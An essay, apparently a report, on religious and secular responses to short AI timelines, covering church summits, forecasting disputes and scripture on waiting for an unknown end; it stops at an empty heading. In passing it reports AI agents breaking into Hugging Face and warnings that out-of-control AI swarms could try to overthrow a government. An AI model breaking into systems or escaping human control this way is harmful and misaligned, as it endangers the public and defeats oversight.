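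His argument applied to the first version of ChatGPT as much as to anything released this autumn. It also gives churches a reason to act soon, regardless of when AGI arrives. A child who is ten today will be an adult in eight years, and if a chatbot is bad company for children, a church that waits for better forecasts will be too late to help that child.

It is harder to establish how much of this has already happened. Jones cites a *Harvard Business Review* article that ranks companionship as the most common use of generative AI and "finding purpose" as the third. He also describes a boy who died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot. Jones grants that the boy may already have been unwell, but he thinks religious groups still have to respond because caring for vulnerable people is their job. Churches have experimented with AI too, and one in Lucerne installed a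 chatbot that answered questions as if it were Jesus, then had to deny rumours that it was hearing confessions. These examples are reasons for concern, but they do not measure AI's effect on faith or character in general. Gong said in Istanbul that AI's effects on people's relationships with God and with each other are among the hardest to measure.

Not all friction is holy. At the same summit, a Presbyterian pastor from rural Iowa described taking 19 students on a trip to Florida. In about 45 minutes, he used AI to build an app that collected everyone's taco order within a spending limit, and he spent the time he saved with the students. Another man had made an avatar of himself so that his wife, who has dementia and lives in a care facility, could talk to it when he was away. Martinez's question is worth asking about the avatar, and two loving people could answer it differently.

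The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.), the Episcopalians, the United Methodists and Martinez's Lutherans all took part in this event, although the *Wall Street Journal* called it a Presbyterian summit. Two United Methodist agencies hosted it in Nashville from 24 to 27 August, according to Christianity Daily's *United Methodist Agencies Host Summit on AI’s Impact on Church and Society* (2026). The Presbyterians helped start the series. According to the Presbyterian Foundation's *Luminosity Conference invites attendees to study the future of AI*, their innovation office wanted to discuss ChatGPT with other churches soon after its release, and the first summit followed in Seattle in 2024.

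The summit's theme this year was human agency, people's capacity to choose and act for themselves, but speakers also discussed the speed of AI. United Methodist News' *Summit probes the danger and benefits of AI* (2026) reports that Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told church leaders that the world was "going to get really strange really fast" and that their people would need them to lead. A leader who doubted Green's prediction could still have considered Martinez's question.

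Set side by side, these initiatives ask for fairly modest things:

| Date | Who acted | Audience | Request or aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | Moore, Rodriguez and other Christian leaders | President Trump | An advisory council that includes people of faith; no machines that nobody can control |
| 23 June 2025 | Logos & Sofia coalition | Leaders of Congress | No federal ban on state AI laws |
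| 29 July 2025 | Gong | Religious leaders | A shared test of how AI systems represent religion and its values |
| 24–27 August 2026 | Four Protestant denominations | Their own leaders and members | Help in deciding how churches should engage with AI |
| 16 September 2026 | US Catholic bishops | Congress | Safety rules and protection for children online |

These leaders mostly want governments to restrain AI and believers to use it carefully. None of them asks a congregation to spend its reserves or drop its long-term projects.

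### Jones's argument for moving fast

William Jones tries to connect the public danger to the private one in an article for the magazine *Liberty*. A Seventh-day Adventist website republished it in November 2025 with his name but no job or organisation, so readers of that version cannot tell whether he speaks for a church, a campaign or himself.

Jones argues that a few chief executives are racing to build systems that outcompete people at every cognitive task, and are accepting the risks on everyone's behalf. He lists lost jobs, biological and cyber attacks, automated warfare, a gradual surrender of control to machines, and governments or corporations with far too much power. He then argues that the beliefs behind the race are unrepresentative. The main one is transhumanism, the view that people may, or even must, use technology to improve on human nature. Most people have never accepted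 this view and many religions object to it, yet discussions of AI largely leave out religious concerns.

Jones wants believers to "move fast and preserve things", a play on Silicon Valley's old talk of moving fast and breaking things. He gives faith groups two jobs. In public policy, they should press for licensing, safety standards and legal liability. In what he calls public ethics, they should defend the true, the good and the beautiful against machines that can flatter and manipulate people all day.

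Moving fast, as that slogan urges, makes sense if AI is about to change society, but Jones simply asserts that it is. The slogan's other half, preserving things, makes sense however quickly AI develops. The church council member who wanted to train ministers was trying to preserve something, even though she accepted that AI would probably arrive first.

Jones has weaker grounds for writing that superhuman autonomous systems would be uncontrollable "by nature". Amodei, who wants extra time for alignment research, evidently thinks that people might learn to control them. If Jones is right, licensing also looks like a weak remedy, unless the regulator plans to refuse every licence. Jones's practical proposals need only the more moderate premise that nobody yet knows how to control such systems.

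### Appeals beyond Christianity

Christians wrote most of the American letters, but leaders of other religions made commitments on AI before short timelines became a mainstream political worry. In July 2024, representatives of eleven religions, including Buddhism and Hinduism, met in Hiroshima to support the Rome Call, a set of ethical commitments on AI. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reported sixteen new signatories.

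Jewish and Christian leaders signed a joint statement in Rome on 23 October 2025 saying that AI must stay under human control and must not damage human dignity, Christian Daily reported in *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. The following June, in *Marrying Wisdom to Action*, Rabbi David Rosen (2026) offered religious leaders his thoughts on AI before a council meeting of Religions for Peace, the interfaith movement that Gong had addressed. Rosen is one of the movement's co-presidents and has worked on an ethical framework for AI. According to the heading above his article, religious leaders must act to shape AI.

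The first name on the Logos & Sofia letter is Imam Abdullah Antepli of Duke University. Jones also mentions a Nigerian coalition of Muslim and Christian leaders that is building a movement around ideas like Gong's.

A Hindu appeal in ABP Live, *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to the AI safety community's concerns than most of the Christian letters do. It calls for India to convene an interfaith dialogue on AI ethics and preventing catastrophic risks, and proposes an international council on AI ethics and human survival. It draws on the Gayatri Mantra, an ancient prayer recited by millions of Indians, in which worshippers ask for their intellect to be guided rather than for power or success. The essay concludes that a society that gains knowledge faster than wisdom will suffer for it, so faster AI progress makes work on human character more urgent. It gives no dates. It also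 argues that rival countries can cooperate against shared disasters before they settle their other quarrels, which is roughly what Amodei hopes for in the last of his three steps.

Among Buddhists, Jones names a group called Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI. The Monastic Academy, a Buddhist training community in Vermont under the teacher Soryu Forall, is unusual because it went well beyond statements and reorganised itself around the risk from AI. A small monastery whose residents chose to live together can change its purpose far more easily than a parish with a school, a payroll and several hundred members who never agreed to such a change.

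### What religious bodies can add

Religious leaders who want a say over AI usually claim that they bring trust, reach and a moral vocabulary. An engineer might object that none of these helps if bishops don't understand the technology. In a video quoted in WFTV's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections*, Bishop Cantú admitted that "we don't know much" about technology, "but we're learning quickly."

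Religious bodies have wide reach, and those that own hospitals and shares can act on AI without waiting for Congress. The four denominations at the Nashville summit have more than 44,000 congregations and 12 million members. Catholic hospitals treat more than one in seven American patients each day. In November the Catholic bishops updated their investment guidelines, which other Catholic institutions also use, to rule out companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity.

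But being able to reach members doesn't mean being ready to do so. The Nashville summit drew 165 people in person and 402 online. The National Council of Churches has 37 member denominations with about 30 million people, and its governing board met in October, a month after Hinton told Congress it had perhaps a year. The board adopted four statements, on religious freedom, the death penalty, Cuba and voting. Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026) reports that AI was discussed at a breakfast and that a fuller gathering is planned for early 2027. By then, between a third and half of the time Hinton estimated will have passed. The council can't act quickly, though its priorities may have been right, since an election was weeks away.

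The claim that the public trusts religious leaders to play this role has less support. Gong told his audience that people everywhere, believers or not, want religious and moral leaders to help make AI safe. He cited a survey showing that 76% of the world's people identify with a religion, but that figure doesn't measure how many want their clergy involved in AI policy.

AI companies seem to want religious approval. Anthropic held a series of meetings with religious leaders this year about how its models could draw on their traditions. Higgins also mentions a *New York Times* report that the company unsuccessfully lobbied the Vatican to change its view on whether AI could be conscious. Clergy who are new to the subject are easy to impress. In September, about 30 bishops spent two and a half hours hearing from seven technology experts, all from four companies. The meeting's rules limit what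 anyone may repeat, so outsiders cannot check whether the account was balanced. The bishops have since made a sensible start by taking on three academic consultants, including the bioethicist Charles Camosy.

Kim says the multifaith statement he signed in Rome supplied a shared moral vocabulary. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action* lists its five principles as accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity or the common good. Any company's ethics policy might contain the first four, but religion has something of its own to say about dignity. If people matter because God made them, they matter just as much after a machine has outdone them at everything. Gong made this point about superintelligence, saying that even if it arrives, reasoning has its limits and people are more than their reasoning. Secular philosophers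 can also defend equal human worth, but a congregation already practises it every week with people who are very old, very young or out of work.

How much technical knowledge a religious body needs depends on what it is trying to do. A chaplain can judge whether a dying patient should have a person at the bedside without knowing how a neural network works, but judging whether OpenAI's test environments will contain its models takes technical knowledge. Gong's proposed "Faith Community AI Evaluation" falls in between. Each religion would write training material that describes its history and beliefs accurately, then work with others to run tests and publish the results. This is a clever choice of test because believers are the experts on that subject. However, passing it would not show that a model won't break into other people's computers.

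Some moral demands also mean little until someone specifies the technical details. The Catholic bishops have asked for human oversight when employers use AI to make decisions about staff. Blaze Media gives the hypothetical example of a manager who approves an AI system's rejection of a well-qualified applicant but can't explain it. That oversight doesn't help the applicant. To make their request useful, the bishops would need engineers to help them specify what the manager must be able to see, explain and correct.

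## The secular case against planning around an early date

A charity can want safeguards on AI soon, as the bishops do, without organising itself around 2027 or 2030. Most of the secular writers who advise this expect AI to have large effects, but they object to basing plans on a date that nobody knows. Some also think that talk of an early date is itself harmful.

### Why Ord thinks everyone should be unsure

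Ord's Forethought essay begins with a long-running disagreement. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Neither man is ignoring the evidence, so anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe that well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be closer to the truth. Ord thinks nobody is justified in believing this, because when equally capable people disagree, the other person is right about half the time. The forecasters also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

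Each expert is also unsure. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each drew a probability curve for when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped considerably, and Ord suggests that blending the three would be a reasonable approach. Epoch AI collected other leading estimates that year, and each had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

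So Ord recommends "broad timelines", his term for spreading probability over a wide range of years. His own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He imagines a clever policymaker who studies Kokotajlo's curve and concludes that the forecaster has no idea when AGI will come, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks this understates how informative the curve is, but is a much better summary than "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five.

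His rule about disagreement works best when everyone has seen the same evidence, and by November 2026 they had not. Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, and he recently led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Ord gave a 10% chance to the next three years. Counting the two men's views equally would be odd if one of them has seen much more of what the companies are doing.

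But insiders remain uncertain despite their better access. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic blacked out had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it. A blend of expert forecasts also goes out of date when the experts change their forecasts, as Lifland's group did within three months. The case for a broad forecast still holds after the autumn's news, though the early years probably deserve more weight than they did when Ord wrote.

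### Picking a date and waiting for one

Ord worries that officials will respond to this uncertainty in one of two bad ways. Some might assume a late date because experts can't rule one out. Ord compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others might wait for the uncertainty to clear, but Ord thinks it will probably last until the events are already happening, when only hurried and blunt responses will be left.

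He suspects that the AI safety community is already betting on an early date, so he urges its members to prepare for a late one as well. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, he points out, it will be under a president nobody can predict today. By then, a burst bubble may have ruined some of the leading companies, and unemployment may have made voters much more supportive of regulation. He argues that people who take a late date seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments, and should spend less time on daily AI news. They should also keep some slow projects going, such as writing books and training students.

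Ord is close on this point to people who sound far more alarmed. After METR's report, Mowshowitz wrote that a plan is no good if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. Ord could accept both claims. They still differ on how much effort to put into each case, which depends on how likely early arrival is and how much anyone could do about it in the time available.

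### What happens to people who name a year

If AI arrives in 2035, the people who have spent their careers on its dangers will be needed then. Ord fears that nobody will listen to them, because the public will remember earlier warnings about years that passed quietly. Forecasters have limited control over what the public remembers. Kokotajlo said in an interview that he expected mass unemployment to begin between 2028 and 2030. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü covered the interview in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, under a headline that gave the start date as 2028.

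*AI 2027* is the obvious test of Ord's fear. In his *2025 letter*, Dan Wang, who writes about China's technology, called it the most-read essay from Silicon Valley in 2025. He also complained that it repeatedly put important context in footnotes, and he couldn't see why the title said 2027 when its writers' own median was later. For most of the next year, the scenario looked too fast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress was about 65% of the pace they had described. At that rate, the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July they thought the figure was nearer 75%.

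After METR's report came out, Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was speeding up AI research enough to put the world five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier grade of 65% still stands, because it aggregated many predictions, while the five-month figure covers only how much AI is helping to build AI at one company and rests on evidence that outsiders mostly cannot see. But the new figure has changed the scenario's reputation. With 2027 only weeks away, its authors have more attention than ever, and Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

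That puts the authors' reputation at greater risk than before. In 2025 they could say that 2027 was merely the most likely single year. In the title of their November post, they say that the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "after all". Their forecast still assumes no deliberate slowdown, but their reputation could suffer even if governments forced one. The year might then pass quietly because of the slowdown, and many people would find it hard to tell a prevented disaster from a false alarm.

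There is still a good case for naming years. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade their scenario because it contained dates and numbers, and they published a mediocre grade. Nobody will be able to grade Ord's forecast that way for a long time. The dated story also reached people who would never have looked at a probability curve. And if AI does arrive in 2027 or 2028, the forecasters' reputations in 2035 will hardly matter.

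### Plans that do not need a date

Some campaigners for a pause are impatient with debate about timelines. They think the danger has been too high and too close for at least two years, whichever forecast is right. They say people should choose work that makes sense across all the plausible dates, and their example is demanding a pause until developers can proceed safely. They consider a strategy too fragile if a team has to change it whenever a company releases a new model.

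They have also watched forecasts lead people into poor decisions. In an invented example, an advice centre expects to help 100 people in 2027, 200 in 2028 and 300 in 2029. Its director reads that the median date for AGI is the end of 2028, decides that the centre's work will peak too late, and closes it. She spends 2027 looking for something quicker and finds a scheme that helps 150 people in 2028. Even if AGI arrives exactly on the median date, the centre would have helped 300 people over the two years. She forgot that it would do good before its peak, and that there was a 50% chance that AGI would not arrive until later, when the centre would have been even further ahead of the scheme.

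Defenders of forecasting reply that dates determine whom a campaigner has to persuade. If transformative AI arrives before January 2029, the Trump administration and today's leading companies will make the decisions. If it arrives in 2035, a campaigner who spent years courting those officials may have chosen the wrong people. Defenders add that most people with power over AI have not yet absorbed how soon transformative AI might come. For them, a specific, well-argued forecast can replace a vague feeling that something is inevitable and nothing can be done.

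This is a good answer for lobbyists and funders, but it is much less relevant to an advice centre, which would run the same service under any president. The case for a pause also depends on dates more than its supporters suggest. Mowshowitz, for example, thought forcing a slowdown was premature until the attack on Hugging Face.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there will be a moment to put a date on. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they class AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI as a tool without drastic new policies or a technical breakthrough, not that AI is unimportant.

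They expect the change to be slow because a new technology has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit. Invention produces better methods, such as a new language model. Innovation turns the method into a product. People and organisations then have to adopt the product, and it has to spread through the economy (diffusion). Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, gives an example from law. The new model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the tool's widespread use by law firms is diffusion. Rising test scores measure progress only in the invention stage.

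Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which AI systems are far more advanced and a growing share of human work consists of controlling them. They call this their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it. They advise governments to reduce uncertainty and make society resilient to accidents and misuse. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology whose main harms are familiar ones, such as inequality.

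A church or charity that accepted this view could take AI seriously without planning around an early date. Its members would lose jobs, but over enough years that they could see the losses coming and retrain.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not softened their position since. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. They also criticized readers who had come round to their side because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing, asking how reliable those readers' evidence had been if one product could change their view of where AI is heading. That is a fair question, and it also applies to people who have just moved their forecasts by two years because of one report. But anyone who raises it about every piece of news will never change their mind, so the theory needs testing against more than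 one result.

### The theory against the evidence of 2026

The pace of invention has risen, at least at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's caveats. The index of test results behind its estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that finding.

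None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is mainly about the later stages. Software is the best place to check those stages, because AI has gone furthest there. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by April. In May, Anthropic claimed that Claude had written 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems. Writing in September, Narayanan granted that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. But they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are any better off. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list a June essay with the claim in its title that AI hasn't replaced software engineers "and won't".

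In informal polls, Anthropic staff guessed that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. Even so, Narayanan would expect such a gap, since a researcher who writes code in an hour may still wait a week for a decision.

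Software also counts against part of the theory, because it shows that adoption need not take decades where few barriers exist. Within about a year, having AI write nearly all the code went from a hope to ordinary practice at many firms. Hospitals and courts may well be slower, since programmers do not need a regulator's permission to use a new tool and can test its output in seconds.

The disagreement is sharpest over a chart that Anthropic published in September, showing how much of its research work AI does at each level of automation. Lifland's group extended the chart's trend lines and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Narayanan saw nothing close to an intelligence explosion. In his view, handing a task to AI does not amount to automating it, automating every task does not automate the whole process, and even an automated process may not produce faster progress. He expects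 people to keep doing the work that falls between tasks, because nobody can specify it well enough to hand it over. Lifland's group also thinks that human judgement limits AI research for now, but expects AI to acquire this "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. The main disagreement is over whether AI can learn this kind of judgement as it learns other skills.

Even AI with excellent judgement might not set off an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest such loop, each improvement leads to another *r* times its size. If *r* is 1 or more, the process keeps going. If *r* is 0.2, a fifth of what is needed, the gains are 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, which add up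 to only 1.25. AI would then progress faster, but the loop would not sustain itself. Naam wrote before METR's report and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. METR's findings show that AI already contributes a lot to AI research, but not that *r* has reached 1.

People who favour urgency can reply that the worst dangers could arrive before AI is widely adopted, which is a stronger argument than pointing to the speed of the technology. Hugging Face had never adopted the agents that broke into it, and an AI company can automate its own research without persuading hospitals or law firms to change. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that a swarm of out-of-control AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as next year. That would be long before most offices have decided which chatbot to buy.

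Narayanan accepts part of this. He thinks that people can stay in control as long as they check the process at enough points, but that a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors alone, could end that control. He would rather regulate the loop than limit computing power or try to define superintelligence. His approach is close to the legal speed limit that Amodei wants. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason for a pension fund not to panic about jobs, but it gives a government little reason to avoid regulating AI companies.

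### Whether urgency helps the companies that race

Technology hype usually relies on investors believing they must act before the chance disappears, and they are disappointed when the product turns out to be ordinary. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI attracts a longer-lasting kind, "deep hype", because its promoters promise to transform civilisation without fixing a date. They can say that AGI is close when they want money and light regulation, and that it is uncertain or distant when asked for results. On this account, warnings of extinction also help them by making technology leaders look like responsible guardians and drawing attention away from biased algorithms, energy use and lost jobs.

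The charge fits some of the evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR's findings appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. He also says that Anthropic commissioned METR's report. AP says that Anthropic invited METR in, and Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, insists that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). McCandlish defends the blacked-out passages by saying they would have shown other companies how to go faster. That may be true, but a company protecting its trade secrets before a share sale would say the same thing.

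As a theory of why people feel urgency, though, deep hype is too broad. If near and distant dates both count as hype, no forecast could be evidence against it. Belsunces Gonçalves suggests that shifting dates often reflect funding cycles, but relies on interpreting public statements and does not compare the dates with the funding. One of the examples, a 2011 forecast by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, fits the theory poorly. Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. If AGI were always just out of reach, forecasters would have moved well past 2028 by now, but many have instead moved towards it. The loudest warnings of 2026 also don't serve deregulation, since they came with demands for audits, limits and a ban.

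Anthropic also made its claim to investors, writing in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. Cotra, who quotes the filing, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so it deserves more weight than a chief executive's remarks on a podcast.

Belsunces Gonçalves's complaint also counts against Ord. A forecast that runs from 3 to 100 years protects the forecaster's reputation because it is almost impossible to refute within a working lifetime. People who want forecasters to be accountable should welcome a forecast with "2027" on the cover, even if choosing that date was rash.

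Wang says he is not sceptical of AI, but he doubts the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so great that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate the world. He finds that people who believe in such an advantage become "obsessively short term" and lose interest in the problems of the next five or ten years, because they expect superintelligence to have changed everything by then. He gives American limits on chip sales to China as an example. The limits push China to develop its own chips, which hardly matters if the contest will be over in a few years but could matter enormously if it lasts longer. Ord says much the same, and adds that the White House considered this risk when drafting the limits but was focused on shorter timelines.

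This is a real decision that an early date helped shape, and any harm would come in the years the planners had given less weight. The limits could plausibly backfire, though it is too soon to say whether they will. A charity that spends down its reserves because of a forecast would be taking the same kind of risk.

Still, expecting an early date is not by itself a reason to race. Lifland and colleagues expect one of the earliest dates, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They warn that China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, in which case winning the race would not bring a lasting lead. Racing makes sense only to someone who also believes that the first to finish stays ahead. Wang rejects that belief, and could still reject it if he were convinced that superintelligence would arrive next year. Short-term thinking is also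 sometimes correct, as when a family warned of a flood puts off choosing a secondary school. Wang admits that he believes "History will not end" as something of a romantic, while the people he criticises have at least tried to quantify their beliefs.

### Why officials discount urgent visitors

Konrad Seifert has a practical objection that holds even if the early date is right. In *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*, he describes someone who wanted him to tell diplomats, publicly and loudly, that humanity could be over in two or three years. Seifert thinks this would fail because thousands of scientists and advocates constantly bring diplomats dozens of causes, each with a detailed forecast of global catastrophe unless somebody acts within two to four years. To a busy official, these all look serious and complicated.

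Officials cope by relying on the two to five people they trust most, or on a team of perhaps 15 to 50. A team that changed course whenever an outsider demanded it would fall apart, so its members learn to assume that outsiders are missing something. Seifert thinks senior people are often the best at this. They will listen politely to a scenario that several Nobel laureates have endorsed and then go back to their work.

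Seifert recommends becoming useful first. An official usually needs help with whatever her boss has to approve next week, not with drafting an international treaty. That work may be only loosely related to AI, but an adviser who helps with it may eventually earn the right to point out a larger problem. He thinks many key people are already worried but lack a clear picture of the threats and the possible solutions. He would press the urgent case with people close to him, but as a guest in someone else's institution he would do so only if he could accept losing the relationship.

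Seifert describes how he thinks institutions behave but offers no data on which approach has worked. His method is also slow, and if Christiano's one-in-three estimate is close to right, an adviser who starts earning trust today may not have earned it in time. Public alarm, meanwhile, helped put AI bills before Congress within weeks this autumn.

But Seifert allows for that. He says most institutions change course only after a harsh shock, and the attack on Hugging Face was one. People are more likely to listen to loud warnings after a shock, and officials who suddenly need a workable proposal will probably ask someone they already know for one.

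## The religious case for steady work when the date is unknown

Seifert's adviser helps officials with routine business because she cannot know when a shock will make them listen. Religious teachers have long given similar advice about death and the end of the world, telling people to expect both, be ready for them, and carry on with their ordinary duties. Some believers now apply this advice to AI. It suits much of what a congregation does, but the teachers who first gave it were mostly thinking of events that no government or engineer could prevent.

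### What Jesus and Paul told people to do while they waited

In Mark's Gospel (13:32), Jesus says that only God the Father knows the day or the hour of the end, and that neither the angels nor he himself knows it. He then describes a man who leaves home on a journey and gives each of his servants a job. The man tells the doorkeeper to stay awake and keep watch, while the other servants have different work to do.

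Matthew (chapters 24 and 25) has several more stories on this theme. One servant is busy feeding the household when his master returns, while another decides the master is late and starts beating his fellow servants. Ten bridesmaids wait with lamps for a bridegroom who does not appear until midnight, and the five who brought no spare oil miss the wedding. A man comes home after a long time abroad, praises the servants who traded with the money he left them, and condemns the one who buried it out of fear. In the final scene, a king judges people by whether they fed the hungry and visited the sick and the imprisoned.

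The parable of the ten bridesmaids applies to people who expect a short wait, although it sounds like a warning to those who think they have plenty of time. The groom is late, and the five foolish bridesmaids fail because they brought only enough oil for a short wait. A charity that ran down its reserves because it expected AGI in 2027, and had nothing left in 2035, would be in the same position.

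Jesus also tells people in Judea to run to the hills at once, without going back for a coat, when they see a particular desecration of the holy place. He tells his followers to watch for signs, just as they know summer is near when a fig tree puts out new leaves. People can therefore watch the evidence and act very fast without knowing the date. The signal to run is an event they can see for themselves. An organisation can similarly decide in advance which events would make it change its plans.

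Some Christians in Thessalonica, in northern Greece, had stopped working. In the second letter to their church, Paul tells them not to panic at any message, even a letter supposedly from him, claiming that the day of the Lord has already come. A chapter later he tells the idle to work quietly and earn their own bread, and repeats his rule that anyone unwilling to work should not eat. The letter never says why they had stopped. Readers often connect the two passages and infer, reasonably, that they thought the end had come, but some scholars think they were simply living off richer members. Many scholars also doubt that Paul wrote the letter. The rule is about people who refuse to work, and it would be cruel to quote it at somebody who has lost their job to a machine.

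### Why the rabbis cursed people who calculated the end

The Talmud, a collection of early rabbinic law and debate, contains a blunter warning. In the tractate Sanhedrin (97b), Rabbi Samuel bar Naḥmani quotes Rabbi Jonathan, whose words Posen Library's *The Time of the Messiah's Arrival* translates as "May those who calculate the end of days be cursed". In the Hebrew, the curse falls on their bones. According to Dafyomi.co.il, one later commentator took this to mean the bone from which God will revive the dead, and so read the curse as denying resurrection to people who despair of the Messiah.

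Rabbi Jonathan opposed calculating when the Messiah will come because, when the date passes without him, believers will lose hope and say that he is never coming. They should instead keep waiting for him, according to the translation in Sefaria's *Predicting the Arrival of Mashiach*. Ord similarly worries that the public will lose interest if 2027 passes quietly. In both cases, people would stop preparing for something that may still be coming.

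Two other rabbis go further. When Rabbi Zeira found colleagues discussing the Messiah's arrival, he begged them not to delay it by calculating the date. In Sefaria's text, he cites a teaching that three things come only when people's minds are elsewhere: the Messiah, a lost item and a scorpion. In the passage quoted by the Steinsaltz Center, Rav says that all the calculated dates have passed and that the Messiah's coming now depends only on repentance and good deeds. The Talmud also teaches that people should wait even if God's justice is holding the Messiah back, because waiting itself earns a reward.

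Jewish scholars tried to calculate the date both before and after the curse. The same discussion records that Rabbi Akiva and others had looked for it in verses from Daniel, the Psalms and Haggai. Major medieval scholars, including Ibn Ezra and Abarbanel, later made their own calculations. Jewish tradition therefore includes both the calculations and the warning against them, and quoting only the curse gives one side of an old argument.

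### Planting a tree as the end arrives

Islamic tradition gives the same advice briefly. When a man asked Muhammad when the Hour (the end of the world) would come, Muhammad asked what he had prepared for it. The exchange appears in the two most respected collections of hadith, reports of what Muhammad said and did. Another hadith, about a sapling, resembles sayings in other traditions, and people often confuse their wording and origins.

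| Speaker, according to tradition | The news | The advice | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yohanan ben Zakkai, a first-century rabbi | The Messiah has come | Plant the sapling in your hand, then go out to greet him | *Avot de-Rabbi Natan*, a rabbinic collection from some centuries later |
| Muhammad | The Hour has come | Anyone holding a palm shoot should plant it if he can | Ninth-century collections by Ibn Hanbal and al-Bukhari |
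| Abdullah ibn Salam, a companion of Muhammad | The Antichrist has appeared | Finish planting properly, because people will still be living afterwards | The same collection by al-Bukhari |
| Martin Luther, who died in 1546 | The world will end tomorrow | Plant an apple tree today | A German pastor's letter of October 1944 |

The saying attributed to Luther is almost certainly not his. The theologian Martin Schloemann traced its history and found nothing earlier than the 1944 letter, in which Karl Lotz encouraged fellow Protestants near the end of the war. The hadith about the Hour is much better attested, and the modern scholar al-Albani judged it authentic. But citing it only as "Bukhari" can mislead, because it comes from Bukhari's book on manners, *al-Adab al-Mufrad*, which has less authority than his *Sahih*.

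These sayings give two reasons for planting. Yohanan and Abdullah ibn Salam both expect life to go on, so the tree will be useful, and the news is no excuse for leaving a job half done. If the Hour has come, nobody will eat the dates, and planting is worthwhile only as an act of obedience or care. The first reason is enough for someone who thinks AI will change the world without ending it. It also applies to most of the work that people are tempted to abandon because of forecasts, such as training a minister or teaching a child to read, since there will probably still be people who need it.

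### Samvega

Buddhists call the kind of urgency that leads to steady work *samvega*. The word comes from Pali, the language of the oldest complete set of Buddhist scriptures, and means the shock of realising that one will grow old and die but has been living as if that were not so, together with a strong urge to do something about it. The American monk Thanissaro Bhikkhu pairs it with *pasada*, a calm confidence that there is a way out, without which a person feeling that shock would merely be frightened.

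In one discourse, the Buddha compares people to four horses. The best horse responds to the shadow of the driver's goad, the next when the goad touches its hair, the third when the goad reaches its skin, and the last only when the goad reaches its bone. One person feels samvega on hearing of a death in another village, another on seeing a death, a third when a relative dies, and the fourth only when he is in mortal pain himself. A person who gives no thought to AI until it has taken her own job is like the fourth horse.

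In another discourse, the Buddha asks King Pasenadi what he would do if reliable messengers told him that mountains as high as the clouds were closing in from every side, crushing every living thing. The king answers that he could only live rightly and do good. The Buddha tells him that old age and death are closing in on him in the same way. Pasenadi agrees, and adds that his armies, his clever ministers and his treasury are useless against them.

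### The argument they share, and where it stops working

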